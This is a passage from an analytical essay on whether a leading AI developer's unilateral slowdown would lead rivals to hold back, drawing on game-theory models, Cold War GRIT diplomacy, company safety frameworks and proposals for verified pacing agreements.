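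Slowing down now leaves the leader less time to stop later. At a gap of 2.2 steps, followers would need just under seven months to catch up instead of 12. A government that planned to slow down now and halt when AI became really dangerous would have used up over two fifths of its time before the halt began.

If the leader instead cuts its speed to a tenth, below the follower's own speed of 0.2, the follower passes it after about 16 months.

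In the version with accelerating research, Gan finds that the leader can stay ahead indefinitely while using only about 0.86% of its computing power for capability research, compared with 50% at full speed. If the leader uses 0.5% and puts much more into safety, the follower overtakes it after about 20 months. The threshold is low, again, because Gan assumes a very weak follower. Using China's actual share of computing power in Gan's formula raises the threshold to between 3% and 6%, which would still allow a drastic slowdown.

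### When pacing makes the world less safe

A leader can stay ahead and still make a catastrophe more likely. In Gan's simulation, each country has a monthly chance of causing one, which rises with its AI's capability and speed of progress and falls as the country learns more about safety. The follower learns about safety half as fast as the leader. The simulation starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed this takes 18 months, and a leader with no rival has a 75% chance of catastrophe. Both numbers come from an example that the AI Futures Project used to illustrate a policy, and it said it was highly uncertain about them.

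Gan then tests several rules for the leader. A risk ceiling slows development just enough to keep the monthly risk below a limit. A model lag lets the leader use only older models for its AI research. With no rival, the risk ceiling cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 65%, and the model lag cuts it to 68%. With a follower racing, both rules make things worse than having no rule, as the table shows. The figures don't always add up because of rounding.

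| Leader's policy | Chance of catastrophe | Caused by the leader | Caused by the follower |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full speed | 80% | 67% | 13% |
| Risk ceiling | 97% | 49% | 47% |
| Model lag | 87% | 51% | 36% |
| 5% of computing power on capabilities, 25% on safety | 41% | 11% | 31% |
| 12-month pause, with safety research | 29% | 19% | 10% |

The timing of the delay explains the difference. Under a risk ceiling, the leader moves quickly early in the period, when the risk is low, and slows down near the end. The follower, which has been copying throughout, can then nearly catch up with an extremely capable leader. This leaves two very dangerous programmes instead of one, and the follower has done less safety research. A fixed limit on research spreads the delay over the whole period, and a pause at the start puts the delay at a time when there is less dangerous work to copy.

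This is awkward for the AI Futures Project, which regards a well-run risk ceiling as the ideal form of regulation. It wants to slow down late. It argues that going too fast is more dangerous then, and that smarter AI can do more useful safety work in the extra time. It does concede that spending more time at lower capability might be better if companies can't prevent theft and distillation. Gan's simulation is a reason to take that concession more seriously.

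The result depends heavily on what happens when the first country finishes. Gan's main assumption is that the danger from the other country then ends too, for example because the winner intervenes to stop it. If both countries carry on to the end, the chance of catastrophe is 99% at full speed, 99% with a risk ceiling and 97% with a model lag. The two rules no longer raise the risk, but only because it is already close to 100% at full speed. The 12-month pause, which did well under the main assumption, leaves the risk at 94%.

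In that harsher version, the leader's pause helps much more if its safety research spreads along with its capabilities. If the follower adopts half of the leader's safety progress, the chance of catastrophe after the same pause falls from 94% to 47%. A leader that plans to slow down alone therefore has a strong reason to publish its safety research.

These percentages are not forecasts. Gan chose many of the inputs for illustration and says the results don't prove any general ranking of policies. The point about timing is plausible without the numbers, because a follower that copies the leader will get closest to it at the stage where the leader spends the most time.

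### The case for slowing alone

*America First* points out an apparent contradiction between two common claims. One is that China would overtake the United States if American AI development slowed, and the other is that Chinese models make progress by borrowing from American ones. If the second claim is true, slowing American development might slow progress everywhere without a treaty. The essay calls this speculation and says a good measure of how much foreign models depend on American ones would help settle the question.

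The AI Futures Project expects a US slowdown to slow China as well, and says the United States could speed up again if China still came close to taking the lead. The group thinks this would gain at most a year or so, and would prefer an international agreement that could gain much more time. Gan also sees limited room for the leader to slow down alone, and uses the model mainly to work out when two rival countries could keep an agreement to pause.

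Like the pause that Lifland proposes, this plan works only if the American government notices in time what China is doing. The government would also have to act before the last moment, because a leader that waits as long as its competitors need to catch up has no lead left when it restarts.

The AI Futures Project has another argument, which doesn't depend on how long China would need to catch up. American companies can't yet protect their models from a determined state's spies. If they race to superhuman AI, China may steal it almost immediately. If they slow down and spend the time on security, they could have a larger lead when it matters most. This seems the better of the two arguments, provided the companies do improve their security while they wait.

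In Gan's model, halving the rate of copying lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, while cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter lengthens it to 13.5. Better security against copying would slow the follower at all times, but it would also make the follower less dependent on the leader, so a later American slowdown would slow it by less.

Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. It estimates that the United States has about ten times as much computing power as China, which it equates to a lead of one to two years. The safety rules then under discussion, plus those campaigners were likely to seek next, would add perhaps 1% to 2% to the cost of training a model. The United States could then still train a model about 9.8 times as large as China's best, instead of ten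 times.

That is a good reason not to worry about cheap rules, but it doesn't show that the United States could safely pause for several months, and the essay doesn't recommend a unilateral pause. Its comparison with chip exports is more relevant here. According to Astral Codex Ten, the advanced chip sales to China that the US government was considering in late 2025 could have cut the American advantage to about two to one. Once a follower has nothing left to copy, it has to rely on its own research, and the speed of that research depends largely on its chips. An American slowdown would therefore slow Chinese AI less if American companies sold China more chips.

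## The view that rivals copy restraint

Amodei helped found Anthropic on the theory that a careful company can make its competitors more careful, which is the idea behind the "race to the top". In his November essay, he writes that other companies can adopt the safety techniques Anthropic publishes, and that responsible practices attract talented people, which pushes competitors to adopt similar practices. He also writes that detailed reports on risk help the public oversee the industry. He adds that "race to the top" does not mean rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

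If Amodei is right, restraint puts the leader at less of a disadvantage than the prisoner's dilemma implies, because some competitors will soon restrain themselves too. But competitors can copy many safety practices, such as using outside evaluators, without slowing their training. The race to the top could therefore succeed even if no slowdown spreads.

### Staff, customers and regulators

As his main example, Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice the recruits named. He calls the practice only "X", so outsiders can't check which practices spread this way or how burdensome they are.

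Thezvi likes the mechanism but thinks competitors may overestimate how much Anthropic's safety practices help it hire, because people who want a job there have a reason to praise those practices even if something else attracted them. This mistake would help restraint spread until competitors noticed that copying the practices hadn't brought them any more recruits.

A follower's current employees can also press it to slow down. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that senior executives were among those who signed the July letter on pacing. If Anthropic slowed down, sympathetic managers elsewhere could argue for doing the same. But the letter is weak evidence that they would, because the signatories asked for government help with a joint slowdown, not for their own employers to go first.

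Amodei says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. Customers are more likely to spread safeguards than slowdowns, because buyers want models that behave reliably but have much less reason to reward a company for delaying a better product. A business may buy from a competitor during the delay.

Regulators can turn one company's practice into a rule for all of them, including companies that don't care what recruits or customers think. In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees and called on governments to make other companies match it. Later that month, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, recommended similar steps across the industry. Binding law has had some effect too. OpenAI has published a governance framework explaining how its practices fit California's Transparency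 in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

Thezvi doubts that such rules will bind companies that want to get around them. Anthropic wrote one document to comply with the California law and kept its own policy alongside it. Thezvi doesn't see how a government could specify a risk report that xAI or Meta couldn't game. A compulsory delay before release would be harder to fake than a report.

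### Convincing a rival that the danger is real

The leader might also slow a rival down by changing its mind about the danger. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, B presses on whatever A does. Suppose B now comes to believe that a race could end in disaster, so that it would rather have both sides hold back than win alone. With invented numbers again, and A's payoff first, the game might look like this:

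| | B holds back | B presses on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A presses on** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

B now does best by holding back, but only if A does too. Let p be the probability B assigns to A holding back. B's expected payoff is 4p if it holds back and 3p + (1 − p), or 2p + 1, if it presses on, so holding back is better when p is above one half. Game theorists call this an assurance game.

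A delay that costs A money could persuade B that the danger is serious, which would move B from the prisoner's dilemma to this game. It could also raise p. An announcement that costs nothing does neither well, because a company that planned to race could make one too. But B may still explain away a costly delay as publicity, technical trouble or a shortage of chips.

If a rival doesn't think AI is dangerous, the leader's delay only makes it more confident that others will hold back, which doesn't affect its own decision. Unilateral restraint should therefore work best on rivals who are already worried about AI and mainly doubt that others will hold back.

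### Osgood's arms race in reverse

During the Cold War, Charles Osgood, a psychologist at the University of Illinois, devised a plan to reduce tension between rivals that distrusted each other. The Harvard Crimson's *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'* (1961) reports him telling a campus meeting that the rivals' habit of responding to each other's arms build-ups also offered hope for disarmament. In his 1962 book *An Alternative to War or Surrender*, he called the plan GRIT (graduated reciprocation in tension reduction).

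One side begins with a concession, which it announces in advance as part of a deliberate policy, and invites the other side to respond in some form. According to the Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013), each step should be small and reversible enough to leave the country's security intact, but large and indisputable enough to convince the other side that something has changed. The other side therefore needs to be able to check it. If the other side answers with a comparable concession, the first takes a bigger step, and so on.

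Clinton St. Quarterly (1987) quotes several more of Osgood's rules. The first side should keep making concessions for a long time even without a response, but should take larger risks only as the other side reciprocates. It should also vary its concessions, making them in science, culture and economics as well as weapons. If the concessions fail, it can withdraw them with little loss. The best-known example of this strategy is President Kennedy's halt to atmospheric nuclear tests in 1963.

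The exchange over evaluators in September 2026 looked like a first round of GRIT, whether or not anyone planned it. Anthropic announced a modest step and asked others to match it, OpenAI promised to do the same, and two months later Anthropic took a bigger step by delaying training. Elon Musk, who leads xAI, responded "Dario is right", according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*, but he didn't commit xAI to anything.

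The companies have since delivered less than they promised. Thezvi reports that they have let evaluators in, but without full employee-like access, because they have intellectual property to hide. GRIT needs each step to make the next one safer, and companies that only partly kept their promise on evaluators have given rivals little reason to trust a promise to delay.

In *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust*, Bidgood and Revill (2026) differ from Osgood on reversibility. After studying three American and Soviet cases, they recommend measures that are hard to reverse and require enough sacrifice to show that a country is serious. They also suggest discussing a measure with the rival in private first, so that it doesn't look like propaganda, whereas Osgood wanted each step to be unpredictable until its announcement. They acknowledge that three cases can't support firm general conclusions. But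 limiting the leader's risk does conflict with showing its intentions, because a rival learns less from a smaller and more reversible delay. Anthropic's rivals know that it can start training in January, which is part of why it can accept a six-week delay.

In an earlier article, Bidgood cites another objection, from the political scientist Nicholas Wheeler, that good behavior on small matters doesn't show that a country will behave well when more is at stake, and that the temptation to exploit the other side grows with each round. Osgood's own 1980 version of GRIT put much more emphasis on protecting the side that goes first. In AI, a company that has let evaluators in and postponed a release might still abandon restraint when a few months could decide who automates AI research first.

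### The debate over a three-month pause

In June 2026, Anthropic argued again, in a post about self-improving AI, that it couldn't pause alone. A critic replied online that Anthropic should stop work on new capabilities for three months, put all its resources into safety, let outsiders verify the pause and ask its competitors to join in. The critic thought this would put enormous pressure on OpenAI and Google DeepMind, since Altman and Hassabis had both said something like "if the others stop, we would stop too". Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers might not follow, but the critic thought they couldn't catch up much in three months.

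The critic's best evidence was Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities that Anthropic had withheld from general release in April. In response, the head of Germany's federal cybersecurity office called for a German AI safety institute, which the critic had not thought very likely. The critic also doubted that a pause would ruin Anthropic's business, because the company's refusal to let the US military use its models for every legal purpose seemed to have helped it more than it hurt.

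Others replied that Anthropic could make this move only once, and that it was very unlikely to set off a global pause. They thought Anthropic would have more influence if it kept gaining market share, talent and political connections. One suggested that a pause would work better later, when researchers at more companies were worried. Anthropic had withheld Mythos for a specific reason that anyone could understand, and the decision seemed to be turning out right. A pause over vaguer fears, followed by a restart without much progress, would not send the same signal. Another participant argued that politicians would mostly have dismissed the Mythos decision as hype if financial institutions hadn't told the US Treasury that the model was important.

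The critic answered that nobody can know in advance exactly how developers will lose control of an AI, and that by the time anyone knows, it will be too late. That is a good reason to act early, but it doesn't make competitors more likely to follow. The Mythos case shows that one company's restraint can alarm a government, which is easier than getting a competitor to stop work.

Altman and Hassabis have also been more guarded in their statements than the proposal assumes. OpenAI's 2018 charter promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to building human-level AI first, and to help it instead. That promise wouldn't apply to a company that had merely paused. In April 2026, Altman wrote that there would be periods when OpenAI needed to work with governments and other developers on serious safety problems "before proceeding further". Some readers took this as openness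 to a pause, while others pointed out that he hadn't mentioned one. In June, OpenAI wrote that an international organization should make coordinated action possible, "including slowing frontier development when needed".

Hassabis has been more direct. Asked at Davos in January 2026 if he would advocate a pause that every company and country joined, he said "I think so", according to Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help*. In July, Semafor reported his proposal for a US standards body that would receive new models 30 days before launch. If major risks emerged, the leading companies could coordinate a slowdown. But Hassabis has also said that a ten-year moratorium could make matters worse, because chips would keep improving and, by the time the moratorium ended, a lone programmer might have the computing power of a data center.

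All these recent statements depend on companies or governments acting together. If Anthropic paused alone, Altman and Hassabis could continue development without breaking their word, although reporters would surely ask why they hadn't paused too.

### How safety policies spread

The main evidence that AI companies copy each other's restraint is what happened after Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. All three documents set out which dangerous capabilities the company will test for and what it will do if it finds them. Later that month, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies, including China's Zhipu, promised to publish similar policies. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below the thresholds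 they had set.

At the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025, Amodei said the other companies "all followed suit" within a few months. Later in the same answer, transcribed by The Singju Post, he said Anthropic sometimes follows the others. The dates fit his claim that rivals followed within months better for OpenAI than for the rest. Google DeepMind took eight months. Meta and xAI waited until February 2025, the month of the deadline set at Seoul, so the deadline may have influenced them more than Anthropic's example did.

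Dubach points out in *Two Anthropics* that similar policies at rival companies don't prove that Anthropic caused them, because shared regulatory pressure could have had the same result. The British government did apply some pressure in autumn 2023, when it asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its AI summit that November. But a request for a policy leaves most of the contents open. The shared design, in which a dangerous capability triggers a particular safeguard, probably did spread from company to company, though government pressure probably explains much of the timing.

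These policies required little of the companies at first, because their strictest requirements applied only to models that nobody had built yet. The companies were copying a promise to hold back later. Anthropic had already held back in 2022, when it delayed the release of its first chatbot because it didn't want to start a race. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that the delay had "real commercial consequences". A race began anyway after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

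A promise can cause a delay years later. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model in August because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the "critical" threshold in its framework. If OpenAI took the idea of such thresholds from Anthropic, then imitation in 2023 contributed to a delay almost three years later. Anthropic did not slow down in response, saying that its own safeguards prevented the kind of misbehavior that might call for a pause.

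### How the policies loosened

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) added a clause under which OpenAI "may adjust" its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

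These conditions rule out matching the most careless company. But OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met them, and several developers could each stay slightly safer than the worst one while all of them became less safe. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause. OpenAI also removed persuasion from the risks the framework covers, choosing to handle it through usage rules and investigations of misuse. In other respects, OpenAI presented the update as a tightening, promising, for example, separate reports on how well its safeguards work.

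Anthropic's policy loosened too. In 2023, the company promised to define its fourth level of safeguards by the time its models reached the third. It released Claude Opus 4 with third-level protections in May 2025. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* found that the company hadn't fully kept the promise. The policy described which capabilities would require the fourth level, but not the detailed tests that Anthropic had said would give early warning of them. Anthropic replied that a revision in October 2024 had replaced the original commitment. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause and gave competition as one of the reasons.

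Looser safety rules can spread through competition alone, because a company that drops an expensive rule gains an advantage over those that keep it. Restraint also relies on hiring and law, but these don't help loosening spread, since few researchers would choose an employer for its weaker safety rules and a law sets a minimum that companies can't go below. OpenAI's clause also gives a competitor's carelessness as a possible reason to relax. One company's weak safeguards could then lead another to weaken its own, even if nobody has changed their mind about the danger.

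Proving that companies copied each other in loosening their policies is no easier than proving that they copied the policies in the first place. Both companies' models were getting closer to the thresholds, which made the old rules more burdensome, and Anthropic also blamed a turn against regulation in American politics. A senior safety researcher at a leading company told Obsolete in February 2024 that voluntary rules work until companies get close to human-level AI and competitive pressure becomes too strong. That prediction has been fairly accurate, although OpenAI's decision to slow Astra's release counts against the strongest version of it.

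### Spurring rivals to build faster

Thezvi objects that Anthropic, by trying to lead by example with the most capable AI, pushes other companies to build faster as well as to copy its safety practices. Thezvi thinks encouraging both races is a bad trade-off because those practices are still woefully inadequate. Followers that learn from the leader's models make the problem worse, since each advance by Anthropic also gives them something new to copy.

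Amodei concedes much of this. He writes that the race to the top works better for the leading company, which can pull others upward "with more force", and that being ahead also accelerates the field. He replies that Anthropic has tried for six years to balance the two, and that its track record supports the strategy. The record is hard to judge, because nobody knows what the industry would have done without Anthropic. OpenAI and Google had strong commercial reasons to race anyway, which weakens thezvi's objection. Amodei's reply is weaker too, because governments were asking for safety policies anyway.

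A long delay is a harder example to set than a safety policy. If a company's influence comes from being ahead, every month it holds back reduces that influence. It can publish policies and admit evaluators for years without falling far behind, but it may manage only one or two long pauses before it is no longer the company that others watch. Amodei says in a footnote that a company can still pull others upward from behind, though less powerfully. Thezvi takes this as a reason for Anthropic to stop trying to be first. Staying slightly behind the best models would accelerate the field less and lose Anthropic some influence, but nobody has measured how much.

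## The view that restraint spreads only when it is conditional and can be checked

A rival that fears a disaster may still race if it doubts that the leader will keep holding back. Supporters of the fourth view don't think the leader's good example will remove that doubt. They want companies or governments to promise each other restraint, with somebody checking that everyone keeps the promise.

### Four proposals

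*Pacing the Frontier*, which AI company employees signed in July 2026, asks the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for slowing automated AI research. It doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet. It says that society might need more time once AI can do AI research, but that nobody has the tools to slow all the leading developers together, so those tools would have to be built first.

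By September the list had grown to 1,386 names, according to Fudenberg and Koh. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed, and Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In an early count quoted by thezvi, about 10% of Anthropic's staff had signed, compared with 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. Thezvi also noted that xAI was missing, which matters if one company can spoil an agreement for the rest by staying out.

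In September, Amodei proposed a plan with three steps. First, every leading AI company lets outside evaluators check whether it keeps its safety commitments, as Anthropic has already promised to do. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of AI progress, with government help where the law requires it. Third, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance. The steps need not come in that order.

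Only the first step is unilateral, and it is meant to make later promises checkable. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide for companies by the law firm Holland & Knight, says the second step could take the form of checkpoints. For example, if a model could break into software on its own, the developer would have to pass certain safety tests before going further. In November, Amodei proposed putting speed limits into law. He therefore holds parts of two views, since he expects rivals to copy good practices but wants binding rules on speed.

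Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that bank supervisors work only because the government can impose serious penalties. This is a fair criticism of the first step alone, but an evaluator could also tell rivals that a company had broken its word, and the prospect of those rivals racing again would also be a penalty.

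On November 22, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed limits on AI's capability rather than on the speed of its development. Developers would promise not to cross a common limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a "concrete milestone", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. One such milestone might be a successor to the monitors that developers now use to read a model's written reasoning. Restraint would depend on rivals accepting the same limit, and it would end when safety research reached the milestone.

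Pachocki would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word). A perplexity of 2 means that predicting each token is, on average, as uncertain as choosing between two equally likely tokens. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) reports OpenAI's figures, which are logarithms of perplexity on a fixed sample of the company's own code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. If these are natural logarithms, the perplexities are about 2.7 and 2.5. Pachocki thinks new capabilities may appear at a score of 0.68 to 0.70, which would be a perplexity of about 2, but he doesn't know which ones, and he isn't proposing that range as the limit.

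Perplexity would be hard to use as a rule. Companies have different data, so their scores aren't comparable. Training after the main run can also make a model more capable without changing the score from that run, so a company could obey the limit and still race. Pachocki suggests combining several measures for this reason. He hasn't said what the first limit should be, and IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) notes that he hasn't said who would verify it either.

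In the AI Futures Project's Plan A scenario, as Gan summarizes it, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, pause in 2035 when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. Each country declares its computing power. Inspectors count chips and audit data centers, training takes place only in audited facilities, and both sides make their research transparent. Fudenberg and Koh note that the AI Futures Project also considers a harsher form of enforcement, in which each side threatens to sabotage or destroy the other's data centers.

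Pausing together helps mainly because the pause can last longer. In Gan's simulation, a 12-month joint pause leaves a 27% chance of catastrophe, barely less than the 29% when the leader pauses alone. But the leader can't pause alone for more than 12 months without losing its lead, while a joint pause can last two years, which cuts the risk to 7%. That figure assumes the danger ends when the first country finishes. If it doesn't, the risk after a two-year joint pause is 79%.

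### When two firms would hold back

Fudenberg and Koh asked when firms that care only about profit would slow down without a government forcing them to. In their model, two AI firms can each change speed at any moment, to anywhere between a full stop and full speed. Safety research advances at a steady rate, slower than the firms' full speed. A disaster can happen at any time, but only while at least one firm's AI is ahead of safety research, and it generally becomes more likely the further ahead the AI gets. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Until then, a firm earns more as its own AI improves and less as its rival's does.

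A firm is racing if it always develops AI at full speed, and pacing if it develops AI only as fast as safety research advances. A pacing firm runs no risk as long as its rival also paces.

Full speed is 1, and safety research advances at a rate g between 0 and 1. A firm's profits rise by α (alpha) for each unit of its own progress and fall by a smaller amount, β (beta), for each unit of its rival's. Each firm's profits therefore grow at α − β if both race and at g(α − β) if both pace. Racing together adds (1 − g)(α − β) to profit growth, but it also exposes both firms to a risk of disaster that may grow during the race. Fudenberg and Koh represent this risk by the effective hazard, λ (lambda), which is the constant rate of disaster that would make racing equally unattractive. Both firms race if λ is less than the extra profit growth.

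If the firm in front is sure its rival will race whatever happens, slowing to the pace of safety research reduces its profit growth by (1 − g)α. This is more than (1 − g)(α − β) because the rival's progress continues to hurt it. Slowing down is then worthwhile only if λ is above (1 − g)α. The table shows the result, with the cutoffs for α = 2, β = 1 and g = 1/2 in the second column.

| Effective hazard | In the example | Result |
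| --- | --- | --- |
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Racing is stable, and lasting joint pacing is not |
| Between the two cutoffs | 0.5 to 1 | Racing and pacing are both stable |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 1 | Pacing is stable, and racing is not |

"Stable" means that neither firm can do better by changing its strategy alone. In the middle range, as in the assurance game, both firms would earn more by pacing but can get stuck racing. In the top range, the leader would slow down for a while even against a rival that never does, so the claim that restraint has to be conditional is too strong if AI is dangerous enough to the companies themselves.

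Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, because a firm that keeps up with the research gives up less growth. If the danger of outpacing safety research were constant, raising g from 0.5 to 0.8 would lower the cutoffs in the example from 0.5 and 1 to 0.2 and 0.4. Pacing is also easier to sustain when firms are patient, because much of the danger from a race comes later. A company that needs to impress investors this year would presumably be harder to keep in an agreement than one that can wait.

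### A leader that slows down first

Fudenberg and Koh's worked example uses a hazard of 0.9, which is in the middle range. Firms discount future profits at a rate r of 3. The leader's capability starts at 0.2, level with safety research, and the follower's starts slightly behind at 0.1. The leader slows to half speed, the follower races, and the two draw level after 0.2 units of time.

From then on, what matters is whether the follower slows down too. For each unit of current profit, pacing together for good is worth

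1 / (r − g(α − β)) = 1 / 2.5 = 0.4

and racing together is worth

1 / (r − (α − β) + λ) = 1 / 2.9 = 0.3448

The leader's profits stay flat while it waits for the follower, because the gain from its own progress at half speed exactly offsets the harm from the follower's progress at full speed. After discounting, profits during the wait are worth 0.1504, and the value of everything after the wait is multiplied by 0.5488. The leader's total is therefore 0.1504 + 0.5488 × 0.4 = 0.3699 if the follower then paces, and 0.1504 + 0.5488 × 0.3448 = 0.3396 if both end up racing.

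| Leader | Follower | Leader's payoff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Races throughout | Races, and never draws level | 0.3448 |
| Slows down, then races | Always races | 0.3396 |
| Slows down, then keeps pacing | Races until it draws level, then paces | 0.3699 |

In an example with invented numbers, the leader gains about 7% by slowing down if its rival will eventually cooperate, and loses about 1.5% if it won't. A leader that sees more than a 17% chance of cooperation should therefore slow down first, provided it can tell immediately what its rival does once it catches up. The example shows that a failed attempt at restraint need not set the leader back much.

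This is partly because the lead is small. If it were above about 0.29, the leader would do better by racing to the end than by letting the follower catch up right away, even if the follower were then certain to cooperate. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a larger lead makes it easier to be careful, because the leader can take care and still win. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the race has no finish and the lead is itself profitable, so a larger lead is harder to give up.

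Even when the leader's example works, the follower races until it catches up and only then slows down. If OpenAI and Google keep up their speed while Anthropic delays its next model, this won't show that they would refuse to slow down once they were level. Their behavior after catching up would be better evidence, but by then Anthropic would have lost its lead.

### Models that rivals can't see

In the model so far, each firm could see exactly how advanced the other was. Fudenberg and Koh also study a version in which a firm's new AI stays hidden for a fixed time before release and affects profits and danger only after release. In this version, each firm paces until it sees that the other has raced, and then races too. A firm that cheats keeps whatever lead it has gained by the time its rival finds out.

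Suppose the hazard is a constant 0.9 and the other numbers are the same as before. Pacing is still worth 0.4. Cheating is worth only 0.345 if the rival notices at once, but Fudenberg and Koh's formula gives almost 0.417 if the rival takes a very long time to notice. Cheating becomes worth more than pacing when models stay hidden for more than about 0.61 units of time, which is long enough for the cheater to get 0.3 ahead. Pacing can be sustained however long models stay hidden if the danger is above the upper cutoff.

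This is a good argument for Amodei's first step. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators inside a company could report on its internal progress, so rivals would learn of it sooner. But the evaluators would need enough access to know what the company is building, and companies have so far not given them everything they promised. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* adds that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. Rivals might reasonably trust an evaluator less if its income depends on the company it is checking.

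The model also implies that delaying the release of an AI system can make it harder to sustain a delay in development, unless evaluators report on internal systems. If Anthropic keeps a dangerous system in-house for an extra six months, the public may be safer, but OpenAI has to guess for six months longer what Anthropic has built.

### The price of checking

Gan asks how much checking an agreement between two countries needs. Each country can pause or advance, and the payoffs in the example form a prisoner's dilemma. The leader's payoff is listed first.

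| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Leader pauses** | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| **Leader advances** | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

Without monitoring, both countries advance and get 1.0 each. With monitoring, a country that cheats may be discovered in time for the other to restart its own program, in which case both get 1.0. The threat to restart is credible in this example because a country that kept waiting would get only 0.6.

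Let m be the rate, per month, at which monitoring would uncover a secret program, and w the number of months that the other country has in which to respond. The chance that it doesn't find out in time is e^(−mw), so cheating is worth 1.0 + 2.2 × e^(−mw) on average. Complying is worth 2.5. Cheating therefore doesn't pay if

mw ≥ ln(2.2 / 1.5) ≈ 0.383

At the start of the pause, w is 12 months, the time the follower would need to catch up with a halted leader. Monitoring then has to uncover cheating at a rate of about 0.032 a month, which gives a 32% chance of catching it in time. That is enough to deter cheating because the cheat has so much to lose. A country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68% of the time, so a government that doubted its rival's judgment would want stronger monitoring.

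Each country must also gain more from cooperation than it loses to monitoring. In the example, monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27m, or 0.86 at the start. Cooperation gives each country 1.5 more than racing does, so both would accept monitoring. Even then, they might not cooperate, because if each expects the other to cheat, both will advance in secret.

### Why time runs out

The longer a pause lasts, the less time a country has to respond to a secret program. Both countries keep adding chips, and Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, which doubles the speed of research every year. The gap in capability stays the same, but a secret program that begins later would close it in less time. Monitoring therefore has to work faster, which costs more.

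| Months into the pause | Months to respond | Cost of enough monitoring | Gain from cooperation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 1.5 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 1.5 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 1.5 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | 1.5 |

The cost reaches 1.5 at month 18.9, when the response time falls to 6.9 months. After that, both countries would rather race than pay for enough monitoring.

How long cooperation can last depends heavily on the cost. At half the cost, it can last until month 31.8 of the example's 36-month pause. At double the cost, it can't start at all. If a country needs two months to restart its own program after discovering cheating, cooperation ends at month 10.9. If the agreement also commits the follower to match the leader's safety research, and inspectors can verify this, cooperation becomes safer and lasts until month 25.5.

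Plan A's pause lasts 60 months, so it would need much better terms than those in the example. One possible term is a ban on adding chips, since Plan A's inspectors would already be counting them. If both countries also agreed to this ban, growth in computing power would no longer shorten the response time. Gan takes that growth as given and doesn't examine such a limit.

The 18.9-month figure also depends on the follower needing a year to catch up. If the follower needs nine months, which better fits China's share of computing power, cooperation ends at month 8. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would need only 4.4 months, and then no agreement could start at the baseline cost, although one could at half that cost.

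The large American AI companies, which are closer to that last case, would probably need monitoring that is fast and cheap. Such monitoring is easier when evaluators already work inside the companies. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader gives up less by slowing down first when its lead is small, but in Gan's model, a small lead leaves less time to respond if the other side cheats.

### What the models assume

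Both models have two players. That roughly describes the United States and China, but the American industry has at least five serious competitors. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, danger depends on the most advanced AI, so if a third company raced ahead, the two that held back would give up profit without making anyone safer. An agreement that left out xAI, for example, might last only until xAI caught up.

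The payoffs are also invented. Gan says that no evidence guides the choice of how much each country values survival and control of AI. Cheating is worth 3.2 to the follower only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example because the follower can use it for military or political gain. In the simulation, a follower that cheats from the start overtakes the paused leader, but the leader restarts when the pause ends and still reaches the final level of AI first. If all that matters is finishing first, the follower has much less reason to cheat.

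Fudenberg and Koh count only the companies' lost profits as the cost of a disaster. Executives who also cared about everyone else would be more willing to slow down.

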